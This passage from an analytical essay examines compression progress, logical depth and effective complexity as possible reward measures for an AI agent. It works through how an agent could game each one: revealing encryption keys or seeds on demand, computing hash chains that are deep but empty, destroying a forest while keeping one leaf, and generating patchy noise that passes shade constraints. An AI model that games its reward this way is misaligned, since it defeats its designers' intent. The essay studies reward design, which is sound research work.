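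If the agent can't search through all the seeds, it needs about 2ⁿ bits to encode the sequence before it sees the seed and about n bits afterwards. The saving is nearly the full length of the sequence, and it grows without limit as n increases. According to Looks, most people would find this progress very uninteresting.

If running time doesn't count, the gain almost disappears. Before seeing the seed, the agent can encode the sequence as a program that stores its opening bits, tries every seed until the output matches them, and prints the rest from that seed. Slightly more than n opening bits are enough to single out the right seed, so this encoding is about n bits long and learning the seed saves practically nothing.

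The speed prior, which Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, gives more weight to data that a short and fast program can produce. With this prior, C includes the logarithm of the running time. Printing 2ⁿ bits takes at least 2ⁿ steps, which adds at least n bits to C with or without the seed. Testing all 2ⁿ seeds takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, which adds about n + log₂ n bits. Knowing the seed therefore lowers C by at most about log₂ n bits.

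This small bound depends on the sequence being exponentially longer than the seed. For a million-bit sequence, the seed length n would be 20 bits, and a laptop could try all million seeds in about a second. With a 256-bit seed, the sequence would be too long for any computer to store. The generator file has a 256-bit seed but only a million bits of output. Printing that output takes few steps compared with searching 2²⁵⁶ seeds, so under the speed prior the seed saves between 200 and 300 bits, compared with a log₂ n of 8.

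That is still far less than a million. But the agent can repeat the trick with fresh seeds, and about 3,000 rounds would earn it as much as learning everything about the forest. A generator could produce the data for those rounds in a few seconds.

Under the speed prior, the agent also gets credit for a search program it could never run. In Schmidhuber's procedure, the agent evaluates each compressor on the stored history before it receives a reward, and evaluating this program would take far longer than the age of the universe. A real agent would have to store the generator file in full until it saw the seed, and would then collect the large gain.

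Looks points out that compression progress is meant for these limited agents. An agent that immediately found the shortest program for its history would never make progress, so it would earn no reward from a revealed key or from discovering gravity. The agent can earn a reward only when there is a gap between the shortest program and the best one it has found so far. It can create such a gap whenever it wants by encrypting data, then close it by revealing the key. In Bennett's terms, the agent can make cryptic objects whose solution it already has. Epiplexity, a more recent measure, also depends on the observer's limits.

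The table gives the largest reward for each of the six files, again with 4,000 bits of code for the cipher, the generator or the hash function.

| File | Largest reward in bits | How the agent gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | almost none | it already knows how to encode zeros |
| Coin | none | there is nothing to find |
| Forest | 700,000 | by studying the forest |
| Encrypted | about 696,000 | by seeing the key |
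| Generator | about 996,000 | by seeing the seed |
| Hash | about 996,000 | by learning the rule and computing for days |

If the agent still has the original forest file in its history, the encrypted file also earns about 996,000 bits, because the agent can then describe it as a scrambled copy.

### Weighting progress by importance

As a remedy, Looks proposes weighting compression progress by the importance of the data. Progress on the pseudorandom sequence would get a weight of zero, while progress on books or pictures of human faces would count. He calls this "weighted compression progress" and admits it is less elegant, though perhaps more practical. He also thinks it describes people better, since our interest in faces and relationships comes before any interest in compressing them. In his view, even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they are grounded in bodily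 experience.

Schmidhuber's principle was attractive because it needed no list of worthwhile subjects. Curiosity about faces, music and physics was supposed to follow from one formula. Adding weights gives up much of that advantage, because the designers have to decide in advance that forests matter and encrypted zeros don't. If they can do that reliably, they have already solved much of the problem the measure was supposed to solve.

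The designers would need weights for the patterns in a picture as well as for its subject. A digital photograph contains faint noise in the last bits of each pixel, and the agent could replace that noise with an encrypted stream without visibly changing the picture. If the designers gave full weight to all progress on pictures of trees, revealing the key to the hidden stream would earn the full reward.

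Arbital describes a general problem with such repairs. If designers penalize one bad strategy, the agent will often switch to a similar one that the penalty just misses. Rayhawk's version is already an example, since a rule against encrypted messages would not cover a generator that has no message to encrypt.

### Predicting future progress

An agent has to decide where to look before it knows what it will learn there. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) ask whether past compression progress predicts future progress. They study how the shortest encoding an observer can find for a string shrinks as the observer puts in more effort. Usually the length stays flat for long stretches, then drops when the observer becomes able to find a new regularity.

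They measure effort in bits. An effort of t bits corresponds to the longest time that any t-bit program can run before it halts, a quantity called the Busy Beaver function. If the last drop came at effort m and the observer has now reached t, the probability of any further drop is

2^(−(t − m) + O(log n))

where n is the length of the string. Each additional bit of effort without progress roughly halves the chance that more will come. The term O(log n) stands for an unknown factor that can grow like a power of n. For a million-bit string, a factor of n alone would cancel the first 20 bits of stagnation, so the formula says little about short pauses.

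The result holds if coin tosses produce the string directly, and also if they produce a program that prints it, provided that the current encoding is still much longer than t. If another drop comes, the expected saving is about 2 bits for strings produced directly, but about half the difference between t and the current length for strings printed by random programs. Under the speed prior, the expected progress is close to zero.

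Herrmann and Schmidhuber also tested the trend with running times that real computers can manage. They ran every program up to a certain length in three simple programming systems, including about 2.3 billion programs in one, for up to 100,000 steps each. In all three, the average remaining progress shrank as the time since the last progress grew.

These theorems do not protect the reward against a revealed key, because they are about strings that come from a random process, whereas the agent picks its strings to earn the reward. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that for every possible pattern of drops, some string follows it closely, though strings with unusual patterns are rare. An agent that builds a device can produce a rare pattern every time.

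The Busy Beaver scale also makes breaking a cipher look easy. Very short programs can run for far more than 2²⁵⁶ steps before they halt, so on this scale a search through all 256-bit keys counts as almost no work. In the theory, an observer can therefore decrypt ciphertext nearly at once, although no real agent could do so without the key.

Used as a practical rule, the result might even attract an agent to the device. Other things being equal, Herrmann and Schmidhuber recommend the object that yielded progress most recently, and a device that reveals a key every few milliseconds would nearly always be that object. They also consider a new observation most interesting when it allows shorter descriptions of what the agent has already stored. A 256-bit key that shortens a million stored bits to a few hundred does this.

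They do consider the objection that their method disregards content, and reply that taking content into account is like choosing a different prior, meaning different assumptions about which strings are likely. That could make the agent's predictions more accurate. But an agent with an accurate model of its own device would predict that the device will keep producing progress, and would have even more reason to keep it running. Ruling the device out requires a judgement about which progress is worth having, and with Looks's weights, the designers make that judgement.

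## Logical depth: scoring the computation behind an object

Logical depth, which Bennett introduced in 1988, scores an object by how long its short programs take to run. Unlike compression progress, which rewards an agent for finding short programs, it does not depend on who finds them. In his paper's abstract, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Bennett calls a random sequence, a sequence of zeros, a perfect crystal and a gas intuitively trivial, but writes that the human body and the digits of π "contain internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history".

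Bennett treats a program that prints an object as an explanation of how the object came about. The shortest program requires the fewest assumptions, so it is the most plausible explanation, and its running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. Random detail makes the program longer but adds nothing to this history. *Organized Complexity* (2016) argues that such detail can be ignored because a program that needs a random string would work equally well with a different one.

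### Depth and significance

The running time of the single shortest program would be an erratic score. A slow program might happen to be three bits shorter than a fast one, and the object would then count as deep because of three bits. Bennett therefore uses a second number, the significance level s, which says how many bits longer than the shortest program a program may be and still count:

depth_s(x) = the shortest running time of any program that prints x and is at most K(x) + s bits long

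Raising s allows more programs, so it can lower the depth but never raise it. Depth measures the amount of computing, and significance measures the strength of the evidence that the computing took place. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett explains this evidence by imagining monkeys that type random programs. An object is t-deep with b bits of confidence if fewer than one in 2ᵇ of the monkeys' runs that produce it finish within t steps. At 100 bits, an origin within t steps is as unlikely as tossing 100 tails in a row.

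The zeros file is shallow because its 100-bit program, a simple loop, takes about a million steps, or about a millisecond at a billion steps per second. No program that prints one bit at a time can print a million bits much faster.

The coin file is equally shallow. By the counting argument, in all but about one case in a million, a program that quotes the file in full is less than 100 bits longer than the shortest program. The quoting program is then short enough to count at a significance level of 100 bits, and it runs in about a million steps.

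A program containing only the seed and a fast generator can print the generator file in a few million steps. Someone who mistakes the file for coin tosses will overestimate K by a factor of hundreds but get the depth nearly right.

Depth is more sensitive than K to the choice of machine. Changing the machine adds a constant to K, but it can turn a running time of t into something like t² + 4t + 23, in Bennett's example. He also says that depth is reasonably robust only for strings longer than a few thousand bits. The six files are long enough, but the designers of a reward would still have to use the same machine throughout.

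### The slow growth law

No fast deterministic process can turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Bennett calls this the slow growth law. He proves it with a slightly different definition of depth, which he repeats in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* Under this definition, an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps can itself be compressed by at least s bits.

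Suppose a q-bit program turns x into y in T steps, and y is d-deep with s bits of significance. If a program p prints x in fewer than d − T steps, then running p followed by the q-bit program prints y in fewer than d steps, so the two programs together must be compressible by at least s bits. The q-bit program can account for at most about q of those bits, so p alone is compressible by at least about s − q. This holds for every such p, so x was already (d − T)-deep, with about s − q bits of significance.

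If the process also tosses coins, the record of the tosses becomes part of its input. A fast run that starts from a shallow x can reach a deep y only if that record is compressible by roughly s − q bits. By the counting argument, the probability of this is at most about 2^−(s − q), or one in 10³⁰ if s exceeds q by 100.

So an agent that starts from shallow material and wants a file with a depth of four days has to compute for about four days, but it can make a file with high K quickly.

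Bennett also uses the slow growth law to reject other measures of organization, such as the amount of information that distant parts of an object share. Two cells from opposite ends of an animal share a lot of information because they carry the same genome. But smashing a pane of glass with a hammer also produces thousands of fragments that share a lot of information, because their edges match. This measure violates the law because a single hammer blow can raise it.

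The law limits only increases in depth, so depth can still fall quickly. When asked about a bottle of dead bacteria, Bennett replied that it is probably still deep at first and becomes shallow once everything has decayed to carbon dioxide, water and so on. An agent rewarded for depth would therefore lose its reward if it ground a deep forest into uniform noise, but might keep it if it cut the forest down and preserved the dead trees.

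A stronger result holds for infinite sequences. A sequence is strongly deep if, under every computable time limit, the shortest program that prints its first n bits in time is longer than their true K by an amount that grows without bound as n increases. Bienvenu and Porter (2024), in *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth*, prove that a program with access to endless coin tosses has probability zero of computing such a sequence, however long it runs. The result does not rule out faking depth in a million-bit file, because every finite file has finite depth, and an agent with enough time can reach it.

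### A deep file with nothing in it

For example, assuming one processor core computes ten million hashes per second, the 3.9 trillion hashes behind the hash file take 390,000 seconds, or about four and a half days. At ten watts, that uses roughly one kilowatt-hour. The file is then about 400 million times as deep as the coin file, even though it contains no useful information.

A faster program has to skip some of the hashing. It can avoid the billion hashes between two neighbouring values by quoting the later value outright, which costs 256 bits because the value looks random. At a significance level of 100 bits, no program can afford even one such skip. At 10,000 bits, a program can skip 39 of the 3,906 intervals and save one percent of the time. Roughly,

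depth_s(hash file) = (1 − s/1,000,000) × 3.9 trillion hashes.

The file must store many values to be deep. A file with only the last value would be shallow, because writing out its 256 bits takes less space than the code for SHA-256. Storing only the program would not make the file deep either. Bennett calls an object "ambitious" if running it on a computer starts a long computation, and he notes that such an object contains no evidence that anyone has done the computation.

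The estimate assumes that repeated hashing has no shortcut. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) connects logical depth with processes whose outcome can't be learned faster than by going through every step. Nobody has proved that SHA-256 is such a process. An object may also need less computation than expected. Bennett's abstract lists the digits of π as nontrivial, yet a laptop can now compute a million of them in about a second. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he says more cautiously that the second million digits have "the possibility of being deep".

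A general proof would have to settle whether P equals PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but any amount of time. If the two are equal, long computations in a small memory always have much faster equivalents. Bennett points out that they can't be equal if strong pseudorandom functions exist. Such functions would also let an agent produce deep objects in time polynomial in the depth, with very little memory. This is consistent with the slow growth law, under which forging depth takes at least as long as the depth but need not take much longer, and the hash chain comes close to that minimum.

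Whether four and a half days is enough depends on the depth of the forest, which nobody knows. If every short program for the forest file has to simulate the evolution of trees, no hash chain that an agent could run would match its depth. But the file might have a short program that lists the position, species and size of each tree, fills in the rest from a few growth rules, and could finish within seconds. The forest's age alone doesn't make it deep. Bennett considers old rocks shallow if a computer could quickly simulate how they aged.

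In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, the computer scientist Aaronson makes a similar argument about milk spreading through coffee. The tendrils of milk look complex, and describing their boundaries may take many bits. But once a program has the boundaries, it can fill in the milk and coffee at random in nearly linear time, so he sees no reason for the cup to be deep at any stage of the mixing. He prefers to measure the cup's complexity with a relative of sophistication, although a theorem by Ay, Müller and Szkoła ties effective complexity to depth. A commenter replied that the arrangement of the boundaries could itself be deep. That is possible, but showing it would take an argument specific to coffee.

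Work in statistical physics supports Aaronson's caution. *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011) reports that long-range correlations and power laws, often taken as signs of complexity, do not necessarily imply much depth. Diffusion-limited aggregation, a growth process in which wandering particles stick to a cluster and form branches, does appear to be deep. Its dynamics can evaluate arbitrary logical expressions. A branching outline could therefore come from a deep or a shallow process, so the designers could not set a safe threshold by looking at the forest.

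Even if the threshold is high, the agent has to do the computation only once. Copying the hash file afterwards takes milliseconds, and an agent that finds the file online never has to compute it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), which builds on Bennett's measure, allows for this by keeping one fixed machine for description length and separately counting the work a given system has to do from its current state. That work is tiny for a system that already stores the hash file, even though Bennett's depth is still 3.9 trillion hashes.

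### Encryption with a short key

An encrypted deep file is almost as deep as the original. Let x be the original, y the ciphertext, and a the combined length of the key and the cipher's code, about 4,256 bits. The earlier bound on a ciphertext's complexity is then K(y) ≤ K(x) + a.

Now take the fastest program for y that is at most K(y) + s bits long. Adding the decryption code and the key turns it into a program for x. The new program is at most K(y) + s + a bits long, which is at most K(x) + s + 2a, and it takes only milliseconds more. Therefore

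depth_s(y) ≥ depth_(s + 2a)(x) − a few milliseconds.

Encryption thus removes almost no depth, but it weakens the evidence by 2a bits, which is 512 bits (twice the key length) plus twice the length of the code. Under Bennett's definition in terms of compressible programs, the loss is only a bits. For the hash file, 2a is about 8,500 bits, enough to skip 33 of the 3,906 intervals, so the encrypted version keeps 99 percent of its depth.

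If the evidence for the forest's depth is much stronger than 8,500 bits, the agent can encrypt the forest file without losing the file's score. The agent can then delete the key, because the bound requires only that a key exists, not that anyone still has it. As with K, the measure does not reflect the fact that the record has become unreadable.

With a one-time pad, *a* includes a million-bit key, so the bound is uninformative. The ciphertext and the pad are each almost certainly shallow, like the coin file. Yet together they are as deep as the original, since combining them bit by bit restores it almost at once. Bennett gives this as an example of two shallow objects forming a deep one when placed side by side, with all the depth in the correlation between them. An agent that destroys the pad also destroys the depth, so here the measure does register the loss.

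The depths of the six files at a significance level of 100 bits are as follows.

| File | Logical depth |
|---|---|
| Zeros | about a million steps, or a millisecond |
| Coin | about a million steps, or a millisecond |
| Generator | a few million steps, or a few milliseconds |
| Forest | unknown |
| Encrypted | nearly that of the forest, if the evidence is strong enough |
| Hash | 3.9 trillion hashes, or about four and a half days |

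### Keeping one leaf

The agent can keep a small piece of the original forest instead of encrypting it or running a hash chain, because depth doesn't add up over the parts of a system. Bennett compares a bottle of sterile nutrient, the same bottle with one bacterium in it, and the bottle full of that bacterium's descendants. The first bacterium adds an enormous amount of depth, but its billions of descendants add only slightly more, because a short, fast copying process can produce them.

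According to *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, copying a string or padding it with zeros or random digits hardly changes its depth, and a single DNA molecule contains evidence of a long evolution. So an agent could keep one leaf from a forest in a jar and turn everything else into noise. If the leaf's DNA carries most of the evidence about the history of trees, the jar and the noise together are about as deep as the forest was.

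A small fragment of the hash file can be as deep as the whole, depending on the significance level. Suppose the agent keeps only the last 40 values, about one percent of the file, and replaces the rest with coin tosses. The shortest program for the result stores the coin tosses and computes the 40 values from zero, which still takes 3.9 trillion hashes. A program that also stores the first of the 40 values needs only 39 billion hashes, but is roughly 256 bits longer. The fragment has the full depth of the original at a significance level of 100 bits, but only one percent of that depth at 300 bits.

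A higher significance level forces the agent to keep more. A fragment of m bits can never provide more than about m bits of significance, because a program of about that length can always quote it in full and run quickly. *Quantum Information, the Ambiguity of the Past* (Bennett, 2009, slides) shows the same effect in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by a simple rule. A small irregularity at the start leaves a growing wake of patterns, and only a big enough piece of the wake contains enough evidence to infer the whole history. But even requiring 100,000 bits of significance would protect only a few samples of the forest.

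The designers could instead divide the area into plots and add up their depths, but the agent would then put a copy of the same leaf in every plot. The designers could count only the depth that each plot adds to the others, but a living forest would also score low. Like the bacteria in the bottle, trees of one species are mostly quick to derive from each other, apart from random differences that don't count towards depth.

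A deep object can give depth to surroundings that have none of their own. Bennett once picked up the pull-tab of a beer can outside a hotel and argued that it probably made the ground around it nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer. Under a complexity reward based on depth, an agent would therefore score higher by leaving litter.

### Estimating depth

Logical depth is uncomputable for the same reason K is. Bennett notes that proving an object is deep takes exponential effort, and that proving an object is shallow is impossible.

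An auditor who had the hash file without its program would take it for coin tosses and call it shallow. If the agent hands over the program, the auditor can pick one of the 3,906 intervals at random and check it in 100 seconds. Repeated checks would show that the program works, but they wouldn't rule out a faster program of similar length.

A cruder method is to time a decompressor. Zenil, in *Une approche expérimentale à la théorie algorithmique de la complexité*, uses decompression times to rank images by organized complexity. The compressed file stands in for the shortest program, and its decompression time for that program's running time. The hash file can't fake a high score this way, because an ordinary compressor stores it nearly as it is, so it should unpack quickly and score low. But the method would miss any other long computation for the same reason, including whatever evolution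 contributed to the forest.

It is also easy to get a high score without real depth. A common decompressor such as gzip's does a limited amount of work per bit of output, so even the slowest million-bit file unpacks within a fraction of a second. An agent could write the compressed file first, choosing the instructions that take the decompressor longest, and then unpack it. The compressor might encode the result differently when the auditor runs it, but each attempt is so quick that the agent can try thousands of variants. The slow growth law still holds, but it offers little protection because even the highest score represents less than a second of computing.

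*Feasible Depth* (Doty and Moser, 2007) defines two versions of depth for infinite sequences, each with its own slow growth law. In both, a sequence is deep if it contains regularities that a limited machine can exploit only with more resources.

Finite-state depth limits the machine's memory to a fixed number of internal states. The machine reads an input bit by bit and prints the sequence. A sequence is deep if larger machines can print it from a much shorter input than small ones need. Zeros are shallow because a small machine can print them from almost no input, and coin tosses are shallow because no machine can shorten the input much. The slow growth law covers only lossless finite-state machines, whose output and final state together determine the input.

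This makes it possible to fake depth with very little computation. To prove that finite-state deep sequences exist, Doty and Moser build one in stages, and each stage repeats a single random-looking block until the stage is 12 times as long as everything before it. A small machine can't store the block and has to read it again each time, while a large machine has the block built in and prints a full copy for every bit of input. Something similar would work for a million-bit file made by recording 10,000 coin tosses and repeating the record 100 times. An ordinary computer can do the repetition in milliseconds. The file is shallow by Bennett's definition, because a short loop around the quoted block prints it.

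Polynomial-time depth limits a predictor's running time. The predictor has to guess each bit from its position alone, and the sequence is deep if more time keeps improving the guesses. An endless hash chain is shallow by this definition because the time to compute its nth bit grows only in proportion to n. A polynomial-time predictor can therefore get every bit right, and extra time doesn't help. But the definition ignores constant factors, including the billion hashes between stored values, so the designers can't use it to tell whether a particular million-bit file took a day or a second to compute, despite its apparent advantage over Bennett's measure.

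The slow growth law for polynomial-time depth covers processes that build a new sequence by picking bits from an old one, in order, using a reasonably fast rule to choose their positions. It does not cover processes that flip bits, as many ciphers do. *On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings* (2010) explains why such laws tend to be narrow. When the definition of depth uses weak compressors, the "simple processes" in the law must be correspondingly weak for the proof to work. An agent that can run ordinary programs is not limited to such processes.

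### A long history and its value

Bennett recommends depth as a measure of an object's plausible causal history, and he does not equate a long history with value. He calls the pull-tab "trivial and worthless" while arguing in the same sentence that it is deep. When another physicist asked how it compares with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, he answered, "The Alhambra is deeper, but maybe not much." He also wanted a definition that did not depend on function, so that a dead body, a book and a fossil could all count as complex. By that standard, the hash file is not a counterexample, because it took days of computing and its depth correctly reflects this.

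The reply works for a theory of self-organization, but it means depth can't be used as a reward for preserving anything alive. Bennett has not always separated the two questions. In his 2009 slides, he asks for a "non-anthropocentric definition" of what information is worth remembering, and then presents logical depth. Doty and Moser go further and describe depth as a measure of an object's value, or its useful information content. Their evidence is a theorem by Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz that any sequence that gives quick answers to a large enough class of hard problems must be deep. The converse is false, because the hash file is deep but helps only with computing more of the same chain.

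Bennett calls an object "wise" if it is deep and also makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects easy to compute. A table of answers to a whole class of hard problems would qualify, but a hash chain would not. A forest might qualify if its genomes made many other facts about life easier to compute. But someone would have to decide which families are interesting, and a library of DNA sequences could pass the same test even if the forest no longer existed.

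## Effective complexity: describing only the regularities

Effective complexity gives noise a low score because it leaves out random detail. Gell-Mann and Lloyd, the physicists who introduced it in the 1990s, define it informally as the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities, whereas K measures the length of a description of the whole object. They consider effective complexity the closest match to what people mean by complexity in ordinary conversation.

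*Kolmogorov's Last Discovery* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) describes a record of a biased coin's tosses in two parts, first giving the number of heads and then the record's position in an ordered list of all records with that many heads. For a million tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the number of heads takes about 20 bits and the position about 469,000. Together they are almost as short as the shortest program that outputs the record. Effective complexity counts only the bits for the number of heads, because the position contains no information about the coin.

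### The simplest good theory

Ay and colleagues defined the idea exactly. They imagined a scientist who has a single string x and wants a theory of the process that produced it. The theory is an ensemble E, a probability distribution over strings. Its complexity K(E) is the length of the shortest program that calculates, to any desired accuracy, both the probability of any given string and the entropy of the distribution.

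A good theory should be simple, so K(E) should be small. It should also rule things out, so its entropy H(E) should be small too. The sum of the two is the theory's total information:

Σ(E) = K(E) + H(E)

The string must also be typical of the ensemble, which means that it is not much less probable than an ordinary outcome:

E(x) ≥ 2^(−H(E)(1 + δ))

where δ is a small number that the user chooses. No theory that meets this condition can have total information much below K(x), because the theory and the position of x among its likely outcomes together make a program for x. The user therefore also picks a tolerance Δ, and accepts every theory with

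Σ(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ.

The effective complexity of x is the K(E) of the simplest theory that passes both tests.

The forest file has a K of 300,000 bits. One theory gives this exact file a probability of 1. Its entropy is 0 and its K(E) is about 300,000 bits, so it passes, but it treats every accident as a law. Another theory makes all million-bit files equally likely. It is extremely simple, but its entropy is 1,000,000 bits, so it fails unless the tolerance is at least about 700,000 bits. A botanist's theory might fall between them, with 40,000 bits of growth rules and 260,000 bits of entropy for accidents such as where each seed fell. It passes, and the designers of a complexity reward would want the forest to score about 40,000.

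Kolmogorov had proposed much the same thing by 1974, using finite sets instead of probabilities. If a set S contains x, one can describe x by describing S and then giving the position of x in it, which takes K(S) + log₂|S| bits. The simplest set that brings this sum within a constant of K(x) is called the minimal sufficient statistic, and its Kolmogorov complexity is the sophistication of x. Moshe Koppel used the name "sophistication" in 1988 for a version based on programs that always halt. He imagined a string broadcast by an unknown source and asked, in a passage that Semenov and colleagues quote, "what is the minimal amount of intelligence we must attribute to that source?" Ay and colleagues prove that the simplest set and the simplest ensemble have nearly the same complexity, if one adjusts the tolerances slightly.

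### The score of noise

The coin file gets a low score because the theory that makes all files equally likely is a good theory of it. An n-bit string x is r-incompressible if K(x) ≥ n + K(n) − r. The K(n) term is needed because a program has to contain the length of its output as well as the bits. By a counting argument like the earlier one, all but about one in 2ʳ n-bit strings are r-incompressible, up to a constant factor in the number of exceptions.

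The theory that makes all n-bit strings equally likely has an entropy of n. Its program needs only the number n and a few instructions, so its total information is at most n + K(n) + c, where c depends only on the reference machine. For an r-incompressible string this is at most K(x) + r + c. The theory therefore passes whenever the tolerance is at least r + c, and the string's effective complexity is at most

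log₂ n + O(log log n).

For a million-bit file, log₂ n is 19.9. The second term adds perhaps ten bits, and the instructions add the same number of bits for every file. The coin file thus has a K of about 1,000,000 but an effective complexity of around 100 bits, similar to that of the zeros file. With r set to 100, an agent tossing coins has practically no chance of producing a file that exceeds this bound.

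### High scores exist, but nobody can produce them

A measure that gives almost every string a low score might give every string a low score. Ay and colleagues rule this out by proving that for every length n there is a string with an effective complexity above

(1 − δ)n − (1 + 2δ) log₂ n − O(log log n).

With δ at one percent, some million-bit file should score about 990,000, if the constants are small.

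The high-scoring strings are not typical of any simple set. Most members of a set have no distinguishing feature, so they can only be singled out by their position in it. But given any simple set that contains it, a high-scoring string can be described much more briefly than by its position. *Algorithmic Statistics*, by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, calls these strings "absolutely nonstochastic". Finzi and colleagues point out that nobody can name a specific example, because such a string also has a high K, which can rarely be proved.

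Nobody can produce one in practice either. The main theorem of Ay and colleagues says that any string whose effective complexity exceeds a low threshold has an enormous logical depth. The threshold is

K(C(x)) + K(z) + K(f) + a constant.

Here C(x) is a variant of K(x) for programs that need not mark their own end, z is the significance level of the depth, and f is any increasing function that a program can compute. Above the threshold, the depth exceeds f(C(x)) steps. For a million-bit file, C(x) is at most about a million, so writing it down takes around 30 bits. A function f can grow extremely fast and still have a short definition, such as n to the power n to the power n, and so on for n levels. The threshold is probably a few hundred bits on a reasonably compact machine.

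The proof uses a theory that fits almost anything. Suppose that some program of at most C(x) + z bits prints x within the time limit that f sets. Consider the theory that x is the output of a program that meets both limits, with all such outputs equally likely. Computing these probabilities takes only the number C(x) + z, the definition of f, and a simulator with a clock. There are fewer than 2^(C(x) + z + 1) such outputs, so the entropy is below C(x) + z + 1, which is close to K(x). The theory therefore passes, and x scores at most a few hundred bits.

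(The theorem also requires that K(x) not be unusually small compared with C(x). Any million-bit string meets this condition if one raises the tolerance by a few dozen bits and a constant.)

So an agent cannot manufacture a high score. The hash file took four and a half days to compute, which is negligible compared with a tower of a million powers. By the slow growth law, a faster process has almost no chance of reaching such depths.

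### The forest scores near zero too

But the theory in that proof also fits the forest file. The theory is only that the file is the output of some program of about 300,000 bits that halts in time. This is far simpler than the botanist's 40,000 bits of growth rules, and its total information is nearly as low. The growth rules become part of the 300,000-bit program, where they count as random detail. The forest file then scores a few hundred bits at most, and the difference between its score and the coin file's is small enough to depend on the choice of reference machine.

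This conclusion requires the forest file to have a nearly shortest program that runs within the limit. One reason to expect this is that a random process is itself an ensemble. If a q-bit rule and a supply of coin tosses produced the forest, then the theory "this rule, with random tosses" has a K(E) of about q, and typical outputs of the process are typical of that ensemble. The rule and the record of tosses also form a program for the file. By the slow growth law, this program or another fast one is almost certainly at most about q + 100 bits longer than the shortest, so the theorem applies with z set to about q + 100.

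The argument makes several assumptions:

- A computer could simulate the physics of the forest and its evolution in fewer steps than f allows.
- The laws and starting conditions fit into a short rule, and everything else came from chance.
- The forest is a typical result of that process and not a freak.
- The tolerance is a few hundred bits larger than q + 100.

The first assumption seems very safe, because simulating four billion years of the earth atom by atom, though hopeless in practice, would take far fewer steps than the tower. The second and fourth are less certain because nobody knows q. If q were 50,000 and the designers set the tolerance to 1,000, the theorem would not imply that the forest scores only a few hundred, nor would it guarantee a high score.

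Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2010) reach a similar conclusion without simulations in *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations*. They consider stationary processes, whose statistics stay the same over time, and allow a tolerance proportional to the string's length n, for example one percent, or 10,000 bits for a million-bit file. Typical outputs that are long enough then score at most about log₂ n, however intricate the process. The proof uses a simple theory that gives equal probability to all strings that a standard compressor shrinks below a certain size. A million bits may not be long enough for a complicated process, and a forest isn't exactly stationary, since a riverbank differs from a ridge.

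In a passage that Ay and colleagues quote, Gell-Mann and Lloyd warned that without further conditions "every entity would come out simple!" This seems to be true of anything an agent will ever meet, although nonstochastic strings are exceptions.

The plain measure therefore fails as a reward, even though an agent can't make an object with a high score. The forest's score is also low, so the agent can replace the forest with coin tosses and lose at most a few hundred bits.

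A crude estimator might do better than the exact measure. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) notes that even approximating sophistication involves two linked searches, one over models and one over ways to specify the string given a model. An estimator that searches only models it can run quickly might never reach "the output of some program that halts in time", and might return the botanist's theory instead. Later measures include such a time limit in their definitions.

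### Choosing which regularities count

Gell-Mann and Lloyd's own remedy is to restrict the theories that the scientist may use. Ay and colleagues write the restriction as a set of permitted ensembles and take the simplest permitted theory that passes the two tests. In their example, a scientist wants a theory of the present state of the universe and considers it important that the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137. The scientist therefore rejects every theory that makes this value a coincidence. A restriction can only remove theories, so it can raise the score but never lower it.

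For the forest file, suppose the designers care about the pattern of light and dark. They cut the file into 5,000 blocks of 200 bits and call a block dark if it has fewer than 50 ones, bright if it has more than 150, and mixed otherwise. They accept a theory only if every possible outcome matches the file under test in the shade of each block. Anyone with a program for such a theory can generate one outcome and read off the shades, so K(E) must be at least about as large as the K of the shade pattern. If the forest's pattern has a K of 5,000 bits, the forest scores at least about 5,000 and, with a tolerance slightly above that, at most a few hundred bits more.

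The coin file still scores close to zero. A block of 200 fair tosses practically never has fewer than 50 heads or more than 150, so every block is mixed and the pattern takes almost no space to describe. The same is true of the encrypted file, so this measure, unlike K and logical depth, would penalize an agent for encrypting the forest, which is roughly what its designers wanted.

But the agent can meet the constraint and fill in the rest at random. It picks one of the three shades at random for each block, then fills the block with coin tosses that land heads 10% of the time for dark blocks, 50% for mixed blocks and 90% for bright blocks. This takes milliseconds. The shade pattern carries log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits per block, or about 7,900 bits in total, which is the maximum for three shades over 5,000 blocks. The patchy noise therefore scores over 50% higher than the forest.

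| File | Score without constraints | Score with shades as a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | a few hundred bits at most | a few hundred bits at most |
| Coin | a few hundred bits at most | a few hundred bits at most |
| Generator | a few hundred bits at most | a few hundred bits at most |
| Hash | a few hundred bits at most | a few hundred bits at most |
| Encrypted | a few hundred bits at most | a few hundred bits at most |
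| Forest | a few hundred bits at most | about 5,000 bits |
| Patchy noise | a few hundred bits at most | about 7,900 bits |

The designers could instead demand the original forest's shades. The agent would then shuffle the bits inside each block, which leaves every shade unchanged. The result has the right light and dark patches at coarse resolution and pure noise within them. It scores about 5,000 bits, within a few hundred of the forest. (The designers would also have to amend the formula. If a file violates a fixed constraint, no permitted theory fits it, and the definition gives it an infinite score.)

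According to *Measuring complexity* (2019), replacing regular bits with random ones lowers effective complexity. The shuffled file shows that this holds only for regularities on the designers' list. Adding branching angles and tree spacing to the list would make the fake harder to produce, because the agent would have to find random material that passes every test. Ay and colleagues prove that an incompressible string that meets a set of constraints scores at most about log₂ n plus the K of the constraints, so nearly all of its score comes from the list.

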